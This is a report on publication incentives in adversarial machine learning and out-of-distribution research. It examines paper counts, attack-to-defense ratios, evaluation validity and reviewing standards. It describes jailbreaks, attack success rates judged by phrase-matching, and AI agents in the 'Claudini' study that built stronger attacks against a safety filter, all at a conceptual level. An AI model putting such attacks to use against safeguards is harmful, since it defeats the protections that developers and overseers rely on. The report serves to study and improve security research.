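# Publication incentives in adversarial machine learning: the volume of attack and out-of-distribution papers, and how far their claims hold up

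## Attack papers, out-of-distribution papers and how they are published

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how AI models fail when someone tries to make them fail, and how to prevent it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation is a related field that studies how models fail when the data differ from their training data, without anyone trying to cause the failure. In both fields, researchers usually take a model that does well on its usual test, change the inputs, and report how far performance drops. How much the drop means depends on details of the test that are easy to miss when reading an abstract.

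In this report, an attack paper is one whose main contribution is a way to make a model fail, leak data or misbehave. A defense paper offers a way to prevent, detect or limit such failures.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then altered the pixels by a tiny amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a person.

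The alteration looks like static, but random static of the same size has very little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the difference to the largely linear behavior of neural networks. Each pixel's change shifts the output slightly, and these shifts add up when they are all in the same direction, while random ones mostly cancel. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, so in an image with a great many pixels it can be large even though the change to each one is tiny.

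This is also why ordinary testing can miss the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an adversary searches for one directly.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the rules, and security researchers write these down as a threat model: the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong label or one label in particular. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model; a "black-box" attacker can only send it inputs and look at the outputs, or something close to that. For images, the usual limit on what the attacker can do is a budget, written ε, on how far the altered image x′ may lie from the original x under some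 distance measure D. Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs that the model f still classifies correctly (as y) under the worst alteration the budget allows:

robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Nobody can check every x′ in practice. Researchers run the attacks they have and count the inputs that survive, so the measured robustness is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look good. To avoid this, researchers can use an adaptive attack, which they design with full knowledge of the defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to be of very little use, and they wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly show most defense papers to be wrong.

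### From spam filters to chatbots

Research on adversarial attacks was already ten years old when the panda example made it famous. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the content of a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. By 2007 the field had its own workshop at a major machine learning conference. Biggio and Roli complain that many later authors took 2014 as the starting date and rediscovered what was already known.

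Image classifiers became the main target from 2013. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that in that year two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples by optimization. One was Szegedy's group, which coined the term. The other was Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which they posted as a preprint in 2017. The literature then grew quickly. By November 2019, a reading list by Carlini (2018) linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples alone.

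From 2023 much of the attention moved to language models. The typical attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack worked. Success is easy to define for an image classifier because the label is either right or wrong. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether free text is harmful, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early papers searched the reply for certain phrases, while later ones mostly use another language model to decide. The rule, classifier or language model that makes this decision is called the judge.

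Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to tell whether a given item, such as one person's medical record, was in a model's training data. The problem was well defined when researchers trained small models on datasets they had split themselves. But developers of language models rarely publish their training data, and near-copies of the same text may appear on both sides of any split.

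### Tests without an attacker

In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, nobody tailors the input to the model. Test data are in-distribution when P(X, Y), the probability of meeting input X with correct answer Y, is the same in training and testing, and out-of-distribution when it differs. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of shift in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, as when the training photographs show dogs on grass and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a photograph of a fox.

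A good model should treat the two differently. It should still label the dog in the raincoat correctly, but it has no correct label for the fox, so the best it can do is flag the image as unfamiliar. Getting models to do this is a separate research area called OOD detection.

These definitions are very broad. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues describe OOD data as data from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment. Nearly any new dataset qualifies, so an author who reports that a model "fails out of distribution" has said little without explaining how the data differ from the training data.

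*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real use. One of them contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors. A model trained on slides from some of the hospitals was 93.2% accurate on held-out image data from those same hospitals, but 70.3% accurate on slides from a hospital not used in training.

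The difference from an attack shows up in the mathematics too. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a set of damaged photographs, with 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity each. They score a classifier by its average accuracy over the corruptions c:

corruption robustness = average over c of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

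Corruption tests apply the same corruptions to every classifier and average the results, while an adversarial test takes the worst result over changes that the attacker picks for the particular classifier. An accuracy of 70% on the hospital slides therefore means that the model got seven in ten right, whereas a robust accuracy of 70% means that, for seven in ten images, none of the attacks tried caused a misclassification.

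### What a typical paper contains

Most attack and out-of-distribution papers have five parts, shown below for one experiment from each of two works discussed above.

| | Attack: Goodfellow and colleagues | OOD test: Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | A neural network that reads handwritten digits | A standard image classifier that looks for tumors |
| Method | A fast way of computing small, worst-case changes to each image | Keep one hospital out of the training data |
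| Test set | MNIST, a public set of digit images | Slides from the unseen hospital |
| Headline number | The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits | 70.3% accuracy, against 93.2% on familiar hospitals |
| Claim | Near-linear behavior is the main cause of the weakness | Real-world shifts substantially degrade standard models |

In a jailbreak paper, the target is usually one or more chatbots, the test set is a list of forbidden requests, and the main result is an attack success rate (ASR). A defense paper reports how little an attack achieves once the defense is in place. Later OOD papers often take an existing benchmark and report the gain from a new training method. Some of these tests have become common benchmarks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, cites RobustBench for adversarial robustness and WILDS for distribution shifts.

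Even in a careful paper, the results that readers remember may come from different experiments. The change to the panda image was invisible, but the 89.4% figure comes from images of digits whose pixels could each change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues state this limit and add that people can still read the digits easily, which makes the test fair. But readers who remember the panda and the 89.4% together may wrongly conclude that the paper reports that figure for invisible changes.

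### The publishing route

Attack and out-of-distribution papers usually appear first on arXiv, a free server where researchers post manuscripts without waiting for peer review. The template for NeurIPS, a major conference, has a setting for preprints. Once a preprint is posted, anyone can read, cite and report its claims.

Researchers then submit the paper to a conference, because conferences in computer science fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. The three main general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Attack and defense papers can also go to the four leading security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, CCS (Computer and Communications Security) and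 NDSS (Network and Distributed System Security).

The submission deadline for NeurIPS 2026 was May 6, and the conference sent out decisions twenty weeks later, on September 24. It had separate tracks for the main program, evaluations and datasets, and position papers, and authors could submit a paper to only one. Submissions are anonymous and are limited to nine pages, including figures. Reviewers may look at code that authors submit, but they don't normally rerun the experiments.

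Conferences generally accept work that is already on arXiv but not work that is under review elsewhere. The robot-learning conference CoRL states both rules in its 2026 instructions for authors. After a rejection, authors can submit the paper to another conference, and many do. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), so about three in four could be submitted elsewhere.

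Journals review papers on a rolling schedule instead, but some journal papers are now presented at conferences too. To give such papers more visibility, NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 from three journals for presentation at its December meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Acceptance gives authors visibility, a talk or a poster, a place in the proceedings and, most importantly, a line on the CV that universities and company labs recognize when they hire. A preprint establishes who was first and can collect citations, but it doesn't provide that credential.

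### Reproducible, valid, overclaimed

Readers of these papers often run three questions together:

- Reproducibility: can someone else get the reported number again with the same method and data?
- Validity: does the number measure what the authors say it measures?
- Overclaiming: is the conclusion stronger or more general than the test supports?

Rando and colleagues note that companies update many influential language models without announcing it. An attack on such a model may have worked exactly as reported but be impossible to repeat a few months later, perhaps even for reviewers during the twenty weeks of review.

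The model scored 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a different one. If that hospital's slides are harder to read, part of the 22.9-point gap is not due to unfamiliarity and would remain even for a model trained on them. Koh and colleagues discuss this problem at length using the example of wheat heads, which are harder to count where the plants grow close together, whatever the model has seen before. For wheat, they could run a better comparison. Their usual model scored 49.6% on photographs from the test regions, and a model whose training data included some photographs from those regions scored 63.3%. Both models were tested on the same kind of image, so difficulty cannot explain the gap between these two scores.

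WILDS includes only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance. It also lists datasets that were left out because the drop was not large, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and the sentiment of Yelp reviews across users and time. The ten included datasets show that real shifts can do serious damage, but citing them as evidence of how often shifts do so is overclaiming. WILDS does not make that claim itself.

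Suppose researchers try a new jailbreak on one freely downloadable chatbot, using 100 forbidden requests. They score the replies with a short program that counts any reply without a phrase like "I can't help with that" as a success. The program counts 92 successes, so in the abstract they report an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% and conclude that safety training does not protect language models.

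The researchers release the code, the requests, the exact version of the chatbot and the random seeds. A student downloads and runs the code and gets 92, so the result is reproducible.

Then the student reads the 92 replies. In 31 of them, the chatbot supplies what the request asked for. The other 61 are off topic, repeat the question or offer something harmless. The authors said they were measuring how often the attack extracts forbidden content, but they measured how often the chatbot leaves out a stock phrase. The 92% figure is therefore not valid, and rerunning the code would not reveal the problem.

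Even with the number corrected to 31%, the conclusion would still be too broad. The authors tested one chatbot with one list of requests, but they wrote about language models in general. Their data support only the narrower claim that this attack got forbidden content out of this chatbot on 31 of these 100 requests.

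## How many papers there are, and how many are attacks

About 240 new papers on adversarial machine learning appear on arXiv every month. The number that are attack papers is much less certain. In a detailed count from 2026, attack papers somewhat outnumber defense papers, but the count covers only papers cited by a particular set of surveys, and the ratio changes a lot depending on which surveys are included.

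### Two lists of arXiv papers

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini used to keep an unfiltered list of all arXiv papers on adversarial examples. The list had passed 1,000 papers by November 2019 and had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement from the Waseda University research group that now continues it. It grew by about 12,700 papers in 70 months, or roughly 180 a month. The true average may be slightly lower, since the 2019 figure is a minimum.

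The Waseda University group selects papers with a classifier it trained on Carlini's list. Each word in a paper gets a higher weight if it is frequent in that paper and rare in others, and the classifier combines the weights into a score from 0% to 100%. The group adds every arXiv paper from September 15, 2025 onward that scores at least 40% to its own list. By September 1, 2026, that list had 2,806 papers, or about 244 a month.

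The list has 341 papers from May, 295 from June, 220 from July and 226 from August, compared with an average of about 230 a month before May. The increase may be due to the NeurIPS deadline in early May, since many authors post a preprint around the time they submit. The monthly count did not climb steadily over the year.

### What the 40% cutoff does

The group reports that its classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998 on papers held back from training. This means that a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list will get a higher score than a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

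A classifier can rank papers almost perfectly and still produce a wrong count, because the count also depends on the cutoff and on how many unrelated papers go through the classifier. If 20,000 unrelated papers went through in a month and 0.5% of them scored above the cutoff, the list would contain 100 wrong entries.

In August, 55 of the 226 papers scored between 40% and 49%. A cutoff of 50% would have left 171 papers, about a quarter fewer, and a cutoff of 90% would have left 40.

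If the scores are accurate as probabilities, about 24 of those 55 papers belong on the list. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, by Zhe, Tan and colleagues, is about jailbreaks and clearly belongs, though it scored only 44%. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, by Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, scored 40% and doesn't belong, because it is game theory. A 50% cutoff would remove both papers but keep some odd entries, such as a paper by Kim on whether adversarial self-play improves legal reasoning, which scored 52%.

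The list probably also misses some recent attack papers. *GPT-Red*, a July paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues on automated attacks against AI models, scored only 47%, and many August papers about attacks on AI agents scored in the 40s. The classifier learned its vocabulary from a list that goes back years, so it may score papers about newer kinds of system too low. The lenient cutoff also lets in unrelated papers, and we can't tell from the total which error is larger. A couple of hundred a month is a safe estimate, but the third digit of 244 means very little.

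The list also mixes attacks with defenses, benchmarks, surveys and theorems in its August entries, so 244 papers a month is the output of the whole field, not the number of attack papers.

### The field against machine learning as a whole

Growth in adversarial papers is notable only if it outpaces growth in other papers. Conference submissions give some idea of how fast research is growing overall. The table uses official totals from NeurIPS for 2025 and from ICML (2026). The other figures come from two websites that track conferences, MyHuiban (*Conference Information*) and Paper Copilot (*ICML 2025 Venue Overview*), and, for ICLR, from a forum user called root in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*.

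| Conference | Submissions, earlier year | Submissions, later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,671 (2024) | 21,575 (2025) | 38% |
| ICLR | 11,672 (2025) | 19,797 (2026) | 70% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |

NeurIPS had already grown by 27% the year before, from 12,343 submissions in 2023.

The number of accepted papers has grown too. ICML accepted 26.9% of submissions in 2025 and 26.6% in 2026, so its accepted papers doubled along with submissions, from 3,260 to 6,552. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report that NeurIPS accepted 7,896 main-track papers in 2026, 49% more than in 2025, and that ICLR accepted 5,355. Their figure for ICML, 6,352, is 200 below the conference's own and looks like a slip. Together the three conferences accepted about 19,800 papers in a year.

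Some of the extra volume is probably padding. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe rising concern about "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions that are small variations on one theme, and add that generative AI makes the problem worse. Their complaint is about machine learning in general.

The adversarial lists have grown much more slowly. Their monthly average since September 2025 is about a third higher than in the previous six years, and the rate just before the changeover was probably already above that earlier average. So the field has certainly grown, but there is no sign that its share of machine learning research has risen in the past year, and that share may well have fallen.

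This inference is rough because Carlini and the Waseda group counted preprints, while conferences count submissions, which include resubmitted papers and some that never reach arXiv. The Waseda classifier may also select different papers than Carlini would. To measure the share properly, someone would have to run one classifier over all the machine learning papers on arXiv and divide the number it selects by the total for each year.

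None of these figures covers out-of-distribution (OOD) research. The Waseda list includes an OOD paper only when its wording resembles that of adversarial work. An OOD detection paper from May by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio scored 97%, perhaps because its title mentions both robustness and "smoothing", which is also the name of a family of defenses. A June paper by Li and Shelhamer on in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy scored 45% and barely made the list. Counting OOD papers would first require narrowing the field's very broad definition.

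### Sorting attacks from defenses

Youqian Zhang, a researcher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, sorted a smaller set of papers by hand in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026). Zhang took the papers from the bibliographies of 16 critical surveys on AI security and privacy, which the security field calls SoK ("systematization of knowledge") papers.

Each cited paper got one of three labels based on its main contribution. "Attack" included papers that improve or evaluate existing attacks, and "Defense" included papers that certify that a model withstands attacks. "Other" covered surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution, and Zhang left these out of the analysis. The labels were based on the paper's title and the SoK paper's description of it, with the abstract as a fallback. Zhang doesn't report how many people did the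 labeling or how often they agreed.

After Zhang removed duplicates, 644 attack papers (55%) and 518 defense papers remained.

Some of the labels are debatable. One of the SoK papers, by Wenger and colleagues, covers tools that stop facial recognition systems from identifying people. Zhang classes these tools as attacks because they work by making a model fail, but someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would call it a defense. The paper's bibliography contributes 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers.

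### How far the ratio depends on the choice of surveys

Zhang's appendix gives the counts for each SoK paper, so readers can check how leaving one out changes the totals. Two papers affect the totals far more than the rest. A 2024 SoK paper by Suya and colleagues on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. A 2023 SoK paper by Li, Xie and Li on certified robustness (methods that prove no alteration within a set limit can change a model's answer) cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers.

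| Bibliographies included | Attack | Defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, simply added up | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The last three rows still contain duplicates, because the appendix doesn't show which papers the bibliographies share. Compare them with 1.40, not with 1.24.

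Leaving out a single survey can therefore bring the ratio close to parity or push it close to two to one. Attacks stay ahead in every row, but the size of the lead depends heavily on two documents. The numbers 172 and 5 mostly reflect the scope of the review by Suya and colleagues, who were assessing how researchers evaluate black-box attacks and so had little reason to collect defenses.

Removing duplicates also cuts more attack entries (143, or 18%) than defense entries (45, or 8%), so the same attack papers appear repeatedly in different surveys. Perhaps a few famous attacks are standard references across the field. The raw sum overstates the number of distinct attack papers, and Zhang was right to use the lower ratio.

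A more reliable result is that most of the 16 SoK surveys cite more attacks than defenses. Zhang's text gives the number as 11, though the appendix shows 12. The four exceptions are about certified robustness, explainable machine learning, filters against jailbreaks, and differential privacy (a way of limiting what a model reveals about any one person in its training data). Zhang points out that three of these review a defensive technique. The five most attack-heavy surveys are each about a particular kind of attack. So the overall ratio depends partly on how many authors chose to survey attacks and how many chose defenses.

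### Where the attack papers appear

The ratio also varies by type of venue. Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers at security venues (2.10 to 1), and 332 and 297 at AI venues (1.12 to 1). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 123 attack papers and 131 defense papers among preprints and everything else, so defenses slightly outnumber attacks there.

All four leading security conferences lean toward attacks, with ratios of 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security, 3.00 at IEEE S&P, 2.33 at NDSS and 1.95 at CCS. The general AI conferences lean slightly the other way, with ratios of 0.95 at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML, 0.82 at NeurIPS and 0.71 at AAAI. The three main computer vision conferences have the highest ratios of all, at 4.64 for CVPR, 10.00 for ICCV and 17.00 for ECCV.

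Zhang takes the agreement among the security conferences as a sign that security research as a whole favors attacks. That may be true, but these ratios come from the same 16 bibliographies, so the same peculiarities affect them. Papers on certified robustness often appear at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so the 162 defenses in that one survey could explain much of the lean toward defense there. Black-box attacks on image classifiers are common at vision conferences, so the 172 attack papers from the other outlying survey could likewise push the vision ratios toward attack. The vision figures also seem to rest on very few defense papers. A ratio of exactly 17 to 1 could be 17 attacks and a single defense, in which case one more defense paper would halve it.

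The ratio at the security conferences is harder to explain away, since it is about two to one or higher at each of the four. Someone could check it without relying on the surveys by labeling every adversarial paper in a few years of the conferences' proceedings.

### The trend over time

Zhang also sorted the cited papers by year of publication, from 2010 to 2025. Attack and defense papers were about equally rare until around 2015. From about 2016 on, attack papers outnumbered defense papers. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022, was largest in 2021, and then narrowed.

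The narrowing is probably an artifact of how long surveys take to write and publish. Their bibliographies always miss the most recent papers, and Zhang warns against reading the drop as a change in the field.

The widening gap that Zhang describes between the numbers of attack and defense papers doesn't show that researchers have turned further toward attacks. The field is growing fast, and the gap widens even if both counts grow in proportion. If there were 12 attack papers and 10 defense papers in one year, and 120 and 100 in a later one, the gap would go from 2 to 20 while the ratio stayed at 1.2.

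### The second set of surveys

To broaden the sample, Zhang added ordinary survey papers on eight topics, including membership inference, deepfakes, language models and speech recognition. Zhang recorded only the number of attack and defense papers on each survey's own topic. Attacks outnumbered defenses by an average of 2.15 to 1 across 21 surveys.

The appendix lists 24 surveys, of which 21 have a count of attack papers, 19 have a count of defense papers, and 16 have both. The average of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper uses 15 of those 16. It leaves out a survey of machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), which has 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Including that survey lowers the average to 2.03.

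Averaging ratios also inflates the result. If one survey has twice as many attacks as defenses and another has half as many, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two imbalances are equal and opposite. Adding up the papers before taking the ratio avoids this. The 16 surveys with both counts cite 641 attack papers and 442 defense papers in total, a ratio of 1.45. This is close to the 1.40 from the SoK papers before Zhang removed duplicates, and these totals probably contain duplicates too.

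Twelve of these 16 surveys cite more attacks than defenses, the same proportion as among the SoK papers.

### What bibliographic counts can show

Three quarters of the surveys in both sets lean toward attacks, and no single survey is responsible for that. It is reasonable to conclude that the literature, as surveys present it, contains more attacks than defenses. The ratio of attacks to defenses could be anywhere from nearly one to one to about two to one, depending on which topics are included.

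Zhang acknowledges the main limitation, which is that citations in surveys reflect how their authors see the field and may not match what the field produces. Survey authors may skip a weak defense that nobody uses, or list every variant of an attack for completeness. Zhang suggests repeating the exercise on a large independent collection, such as the computer science bibliography DBLP.

Even with an exact ratio of attack to defense papers, we wouldn't know what causes it. Zhang blames incentives, in particular a lower bar for novelty in attack papers, but the same numbers could arise if attack topics attract more surveys. There is also no obvious right ratio to compare with, because one good defense can counter many attacks. Zhang doesn't argue that the two kinds of paper should be equally common.

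A better estimate would take fairly little work. The Waseda list is public, and a random sample of 400 of its papers would be enough to estimate the share of attack papers to within about five percentage points. Two people could label the sample independently, and their disagreements would show how often a paper is hard to classify. The result would still depend on which papers the classifier includes, but the labelers could set aside unrelated papers as they went, and so measure the effect of the 40% cutoff.

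## Why attack papers are cheap to produce and easy to publish

Researchers can show that an attack works with one success, but to show that a defense works they would have to rule out every attack the threat model allows, including ones nobody has invented yet. This makes attack papers quicker to write and easier for reviewers to accept, though the difference is probably smaller than this comparison implies.

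### One success against every possible attack

For an image x with correct label y, the two claims look like this in the notation of the robust accuracy formula:

attack: there is an x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε for which f(x′) ≠ y

defense: for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = y

The attack claim is that some altered image fools the model, and the defense claim is that none does. A single such image proves the attack claim, and a reviewer could check it by running the model once. The defense claim remains unproven however many attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal" and advise authors to try as hard as possible to break their own defense, though a reader can always wonder whether they tried hard enough.

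Most papers make less clear-cut claims than these. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes certified claims from empirical ones. A certified defense comes with a guarantee, which a single counterexample refutes. An empirical defense might have a measured robust accuracy of 60%. It already fails on 40% of the test inputs, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute the claim. An attacker has to lower that accuracy across the test set, and Carlini and colleagues insist that the attacker stay within the defense's stated threat model.

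One successful attack is enough to show that a model can fail, but attack papers usually claim more than that. An attack success rate of 92% is a claim about a whole set of requests, and it needs to be tested as carefully as a robust accuracy of 60%.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers hold attacks to a looser standard. Its main example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper about a model that flags hospital staff who open patient files without good reason. The attack lets a staff member open a file unnoticed, but it requires full access to the detection model, which doctors and nurses don't normally have. Even in a more modest version, the attacker must know roughly 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. Eykholt and colleagues present the paper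 as typical of the field, though one example can't show how typical it is.

Eykholt and colleagues describe two defense papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. One reviewer dismissed a defense as a version of gradient masking, which makes attacks harder to compute without making the model robust, but didn't present an attack that broke it. Another reviewer asked for an adaptive evaluation that the authors had already done. When the authors asked how to design a stronger one, they got no answer. Both cases show how reviewers can object to a universal claim in ways that authors can't settle. Neither case shows that the reviewers were wrong, and Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether the defenses worked.

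They also count 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers on evasion (altering the inputs to a trained model) at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. Reviewers might be more lenient toward attack papers, or authors might have submitted about five times as many of them, with both kinds equally likely to be accepted.

Eykholt and colleagues also question whether a defense must cover every x′, since a real service can monitor its users. They ran two standard attacks on image classifiers, and both succeeded in all 100 trials. Then they added a monitor that raises an alarm when a user sends nearly identical images in quick succession. With the monitor and a classifier trained on adversarial examples, one attack succeeded 7 times in 100 and the other 13 times. An attacker who guessed how many past queries the monitor stores could still succeed almost every time, but only by sending many more queries.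 A security engineer might be happy with a defense that forces attackers to send that many more queries, even though it doesn't meet the universal standard of covering every x′.

### The grid of possible papers

Suppose there are 30 attack methods and 10 models worth attacking. Testing each method on each model gives 300 experiments that someone could run and write up. With three types of input, such as text, images and speech, there are 900. Every new model adds 30 experiments, or 90 with the three input types. A paper that introduces a variant of an old method also adds experiments, because the variant can be tested on every model.

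Thirty methods is a realistic number. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attacks, started from 33 published methods, nearly all from one family of attacks on language models.

Most cells wouldn't make a paper on their own, and authors usually fill several at once. But an attack paper can count as original because it applies a known technique to a new target, such as a new model, whereas a defense paper needs a method that survives adaptive attacks. Zhang calls this an asymmetry of novelty and gives membership inference as an example. Meeus and colleagues, in a survey Zhang used, describe a surge of such attacks on language models after the release of the GPT models, and found that many of the papers relied on weak tests.

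A defense paper has to test many more combinations of attacks and models than an attack paper does. If reviewers expected a new defense to face all 30 attacks on all 10 models, a single paper would take 300 experiments, and each newly published attack would add 10 more. Real defense papers test far fewer combinations, but each new attack gives reviewers another test to ask for, so attack papers make later defense papers more work to produce.

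### What an attack paper costs

Researchers can test many models through a public interface without training anything themselves, and they can often start from existing code. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, includes standard attacks that generate adversarial examples with a single command. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from the four leading security conferences and found that 51% had public source code.

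Defenses can require more resources than attacks for reasons unrelated to reviewers. Zhang points to attacks that reconstruct a neural network from physical signals, such as the power a chip draws. A university group can carry out such an attack in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment and publish it, but stopping the attack may require a chip manufacturer to redesign the hardware.

AI agents are making attack papers even easier to produce. In *Claudini*, agents built stronger attacks, mostly by recombining and tuning published ones. Against one safety filter, the best published method succeeded on 19 of 40 test requests, and the agents' best succeeded on 32. The researchers conclude that AI agents can automate incremental safety and security research. People still chose the problem and built the scoring system, so the paper was not fully automated.

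*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of $15 per paper for The AI Scientist, a system that turns an idea into a finished manuscript. The estimate covers the cost of producing a manuscript, which may not be good enough for a conference to accept.

Conference data show that AI now writes much of the text that reviewers see. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports scores from Pangram, which splits each paper into passages and flags those likely to contain AI-generated text. In samples of 996 submissions a year to the datasets and evaluations track, the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026. Among position papers, it rose from 11.9% to 42.7%.

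The 42.7% figure depends on how Pangram splits the text, and it fell to 12.7% with passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350. The increase between the two years is harder to dismiss, because the chairs used the same settings for both and Pangram flagged no papers in a set from 2022, before ChatGPT. But Pangram analyzes only the writing, so a high score doesn't show that an AI ran the experiments. The figures also don't separate attack papers from others.

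The position paper track required authors to write substantially all of their text themselves. Its chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that another 123 were the authors' own work. The chairs object that AI-written papers shift the work of checking onto reviewers. AI lets an author produce more manuscripts in the same time, but it saves much less time for a reviewer who reads them carefully.

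### A simple model of output

Suppose a researcher works on one paper at a time, spends t months on each, and has a probability p of getting it accepted. On average:

accepted papers per month = p / t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack paper takes 2 months, a defense paper takes 8, and each has a 25% chance of acceptance. A researcher who writes only attack papers would get one accepted every 8 months on average, compared with every 32 months for a researcher who writes only defense papers. The defense researcher would need a 100% acceptance rate to publish as often as the attack researcher.

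If each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance and authors resubmit until they succeed, a paper is rejected three times on average before it is accepted. With half a month of revision after each rejection, an accepted attack paper takes 3.5 months of work in total and an accepted defense paper takes 9.5, so the attack paper's advantage falls from four to 2.7. But if reviewers keep asking defense authors to test against more attacks, and each revision takes two months, an accepted defense paper takes 14 months and the advantage returns to four.

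The effect of automation depends on which tasks it speeds up. If AI agents halve the original 2 and 8 months, the advantage stays fourfold. If they save one month on each paper, the times become 1 and 7 months, and the advantage grows to sevenfold. Agents could also help defense authors, who need strong adaptive attacks to test their own work. *Claudini* proposes automated attack search as the minimum standard for evaluating defenses. This would let defense authors find weaknesses with little effort before reviewers do, but would also raise the standard they have to meet.

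The model also gives a rough check on the fourfold figure. If researchers divided their time equally between attacks and defenses, a fourfold advantage would produce four attack papers for every defense paper. Zhang found 1.24 attack papers per defense paper, which would fit a fourfold advantage only if researchers spent about three quarters of their time on defenses. It seems more likely that the real advantage is much smaller than fourfold, or that defense papers have better odds of acceptance at some conferences. Zhang found a lean toward defense at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which would fit the second explanation.

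### How weak methods can spread without anyone intending it

Researchers might be choosing papers that take less work. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that rewarding output can also lower quality when everyone is honest and nobody responds to the incentive. Research habits vary between labs, and some lead to more publications. Labs that publish more train more of the next generation, and students copy their teachers' methods. Habits that raise output therefore spread, as useful traits do in an animal population.

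They built a computer model with 100 labs. Each lab has a level of effort e between 1 and 100, and careful labs start fewer studies:

chance of starting a study in a given time step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Careless labs produce more false positives. If W is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, then:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

One new hypothesis in ten is true, and labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. The table applies these formulas with W = 0.8 and no replication studies.

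| Effort | Studies started per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Results published per 100 steps | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

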